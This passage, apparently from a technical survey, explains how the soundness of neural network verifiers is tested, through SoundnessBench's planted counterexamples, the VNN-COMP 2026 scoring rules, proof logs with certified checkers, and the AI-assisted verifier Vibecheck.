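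Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *SoundnessBench*, therefore train networks to have counterexamples in known places. They generate random inputs with random labels and put a box with sides of length 2ε around each. For half of the inputs, they pick a point near a corner of the box, at least 0.98ε from the centre in every coordinate, and assign it a wrong label. Training then has two goals:

- At the planted point, the wrong label should win by 0.01. A larger difference would make the point easier for an attack to find.
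- At points that an attack finds elsewhere in the boxes, the right label should win. Training uses the attack points from the last 300 rounds, because correcting the network at new points can undo earlier corrections.

The two goals conflict, so some planted points are not well hidden. Zhou and colleagues discard a planted point if a much stronger attack can find a counterexample in its box, which leaves 206 counterexamples in 26 networks. In two networks they examined, the planted points were on average less than 0.001 from an input with the right label.

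Any "proved" answer for one of these boxes is wrong. The benchmark exposed false proofs by three verifiers:

| Verifier | Type of network | False proofs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| α,β-CROWN, neuron splitting | average pooling, 2 networks | 10 of 10 |
| α,β-CROWN, input splitting | the same | 7 of 10 |
| NeuralSAT, neuron splitting | the same | 10 of 10 |
| NeuralSAT, input splitting | the same | 4 of 10 |
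| Marabou, 2023 version | tanh, 1 network | 10 of 10 |
| Marabou, 2023 version | vision transformer, 2 networks | 19 of 20 |

α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT both use a bounding library called auto_LiRPA. An average-pooling layer replaces small windows of an image with their averages, and the library assumed that each window starts where the previous one ends. When this was not the case, it returned invalid bounds without a warning. Its developers have since fixed the bug. The two tools agreed on false results because they ran the same code, so their agreement was not independent evidence. The cause of Marabou's errors remains unknown, although its developers suspect the interaction with the solver Gurobi.

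A verifier can also pass this test by leaving instances undecided. PyRAT returned no incorrect results, but it also found none of the planted counterexamples.

In the edition described in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, every instance of the benchmark had a counterexample. A developer who knew this could have made a tool never answer "unsat" on the benchmark. Zhou and colleagues had originally mixed in ordinary instances to prevent this. The 2026 edition has 60 instances, and five tools each proved 14 of them, so it probably contains 14 true properties and 46 false ones. α,β-CROWN, whose team had proposed the benchmark, found 45 counterexamples and received one penalty, its only one in the main track. NeuralSAT received eight. The published penalty counts do not distinguish false proofs from invalid counterexamples.

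### Comparing runs with bounds

In another test, which needs no known answers, the verifier runs the network on sample inputs from a box and checks that each computed value lies inside the corresponding interval. A value outside its interval reveals a bug even if the property is true. ACT, a verifier from the University of New South Wales, includes this kind of check.

Suppose a program multiplies the interval for ReLU(x) by −2 without swapping the ends. On [0, 1], it computes the lower bound of N as 1 − 2·0 + 0 = 1 and accepts the false claim N(x) ≥ 0.9. Running the network once at x = 0.5 gives 0.5, which exposes the mistake. But if the bounds are loose, such runs can miss an error smaller than the slack.

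ACT's own results need a stronger check. In 2026 it reported proving all 200 properties in the vision transformer benchmark, while α,β-CROWN, the next best tool, proved 123. Marabou had claimed a perfect result on the same benchmark in 2023. The benchmark's designers removed properties for which an attack could find counterexamples, and they warn that it may not reveal unsound verifiers. ACT also received ten penalties on other benchmarks. The competition provides no way to tell whether ACT's result is a real advance or the product of a bug.

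### The counterexample rule of VNN-COMP 2026

When tools disagree, the organisers require the tool that reports a violation to provide a counterexample. They ignore the output stated in its file and run the input themselves in a fixed version of ONNX Runtime, a program that executes ONNX networks. Earlier competitions allowed a tolerance on the constraints, which could turn a true property into a false one. The 2026 rule allows no tolerance on the inputs and treats near misses in the outputs separately:

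| Input meets the specification | Output meets the query | Consequence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| exactly | exactly | 10 points; "unsat" answers from other tools are wrong and cost 150 points |
| exactly | only to within 10⁻⁴ | 10 points; no penalty for "unsat" answers |
| exactly | misses by more than 10⁻⁴ | −150 points |
| no | any | −150 points |

With these numbers, guessing raises the expected score if the guess is right more than 15 times in 16. SobolBox is well above that threshold, with two penalties in 561 scored answers. The risk is reduced further because a false "unsat" is penalized only if another tool finds a counterexample, and a negative total on a benchmark counts as zero in the overall score. The penalty therefore discourages careless answers, but a high score is not evidence that each proof is valid.

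Near a boundary, tools can earn full points for either of two contradictory answers. For example, the claim N(x) ≥ −0.00005 is true, and a counterexample would need an output below −0.00005. The input x = 1 gives an output of 0, which is 0.00005 too high. A tool that submits this input as a counterexample still earns 10 points, as does a tool that proves the claim.

This seems to have happened in the 2026 competition. On a benchmark of 50 cruise-control properties in the extended track, α,β-CROWN reported 34 proofs and 16 counterexamples, while Vibecheck and PyRAT each reported 17 counterexamples. At least one property must have been reported as both proved and refuted, but no tool received a penalty, probably because near misses have a separate class.

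The reference run also rounds its results. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that an input extremely close to the boundary may count as a counterexample in one implementation but not in another. Fixing the software version makes the verdict reproducible but does not establish which answer is right. Computing with exact fractions does establish this for a ReLU network's stored weights, but checking a claim about the deployed program requires running that program.

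### Proof logs and verified checkers

A proof log lets a separate program check each "unsat" answer. *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (2022) adds such logs to Marabou. The log contains the tree of neuron splits and, for each leaf, a list of multipliers showing that no counterexample exists there.

The example network shows how the multipliers work. Let a = ReLU(x+1) and b = ReLU(x), and consider the leaf where ReLU(x) is active. A counterexample to N(x) ≥ −0.01 would have to satisfy

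N − a + 2b = 0, a − x = 1, b − x = 0, x ≤ 1 and N < −0.01.

Multiplying the three equations by 1, 1 and −2 and adding them gives N + x = 1. Adding the two inequalities gives N + x < 0.99, which contradicts the first result. The log stores these multipliers, so the checker only has to multiply and add. Farkas' lemma, a standard theorem about linear inequalities, guarantees that such multipliers exist whenever a system of linear constraints has no solution.

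The checker first confirms that the root of the tree matches the original query, then visits every leaf. It also checks the verifier's lemmas, which are bounds derived from the ReLUs, against a list of permitted rules. If a leaf fails, the property may still be true, because the failure may come only from rounding errors in the proof. A slower solver with sound arithmetic can then try to replace that leaf.

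*Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) points out that the checker inside Marabou is a C++ program that uses floating-point arithmetic, so it can also make rounding errors. *Towards a Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification* (2023) describes a replacement that computes exactly and is written in Imandra, a programming language with its own theorem prover. *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra* (2024) adds machine-checked proofs for the core of the program. They show that if the multipliers pass, the linear constraints have no solution, and therefore neither does the network query. *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (2025) calls this the first certified proof checker for neural network verification, and says that proving a whole verifier correct would be close to infeasible.

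The checker accepts logs from Marabou, so it cannot check results from most other verifiers. Because its arithmetic is exact, its guarantees do not cover rounding in the deployed program. It also cannot check whether the query expresses what the user meant.

Producing the logs takes memory and time. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) explains that the logs tend to be large and that the verifier must switch off optimisations for which it cannot produce proofs. It proposes proving the property on a smaller, simplified network and proving that the result carries over to the original. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) shows how to remove unnecessary parts of a log, which reduces its size by 37 to 82 percent and the checking time by 30 to 88 percent on average. The competition does not yet require proof logs, but Ladner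 and colleagues name them as a long-term goal.

An input-splitting certificate avoids much of this overhead. It needs no multipliers, because the checker can recompute each leaf's bound from the network and the leaf's endpoints.

### Vibecheck

Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University call their verifier Vibecheck "vibe-coded", a term for software written mainly by instructing an AI coding assistant. They used Claude Code, mostly with the model Opus 4.8. The tool combines several established bounding methods with what they describe as a "maybe new" branch-and-bound solver for graphics processors. It came second in the 2026 competition and received no penalties in the main track.

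The tool's 1,161 counterexamples in that track can be accepted without trusting its code, because the organisers ran each one. The evidence for its 1,947 proofs is weaker. No tool refuted any of them with an exact counterexample, and α,β-CROWN proved at least as many properties on every benchmark in the main track. This agreement is useful evidence, but both tools use similar methods and could share a mistake.

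A user who needs a guarantee should ask for the splits and the bounding parameters of every leaf, and check them with a separate program, whether a person or an AI assistant wrote the code. The use of an AI assistant is not evidence that any particular proof is wrong, and experienced researchers developed auto_LiRPA and Marabou, two tools that have contributed to false proofs.
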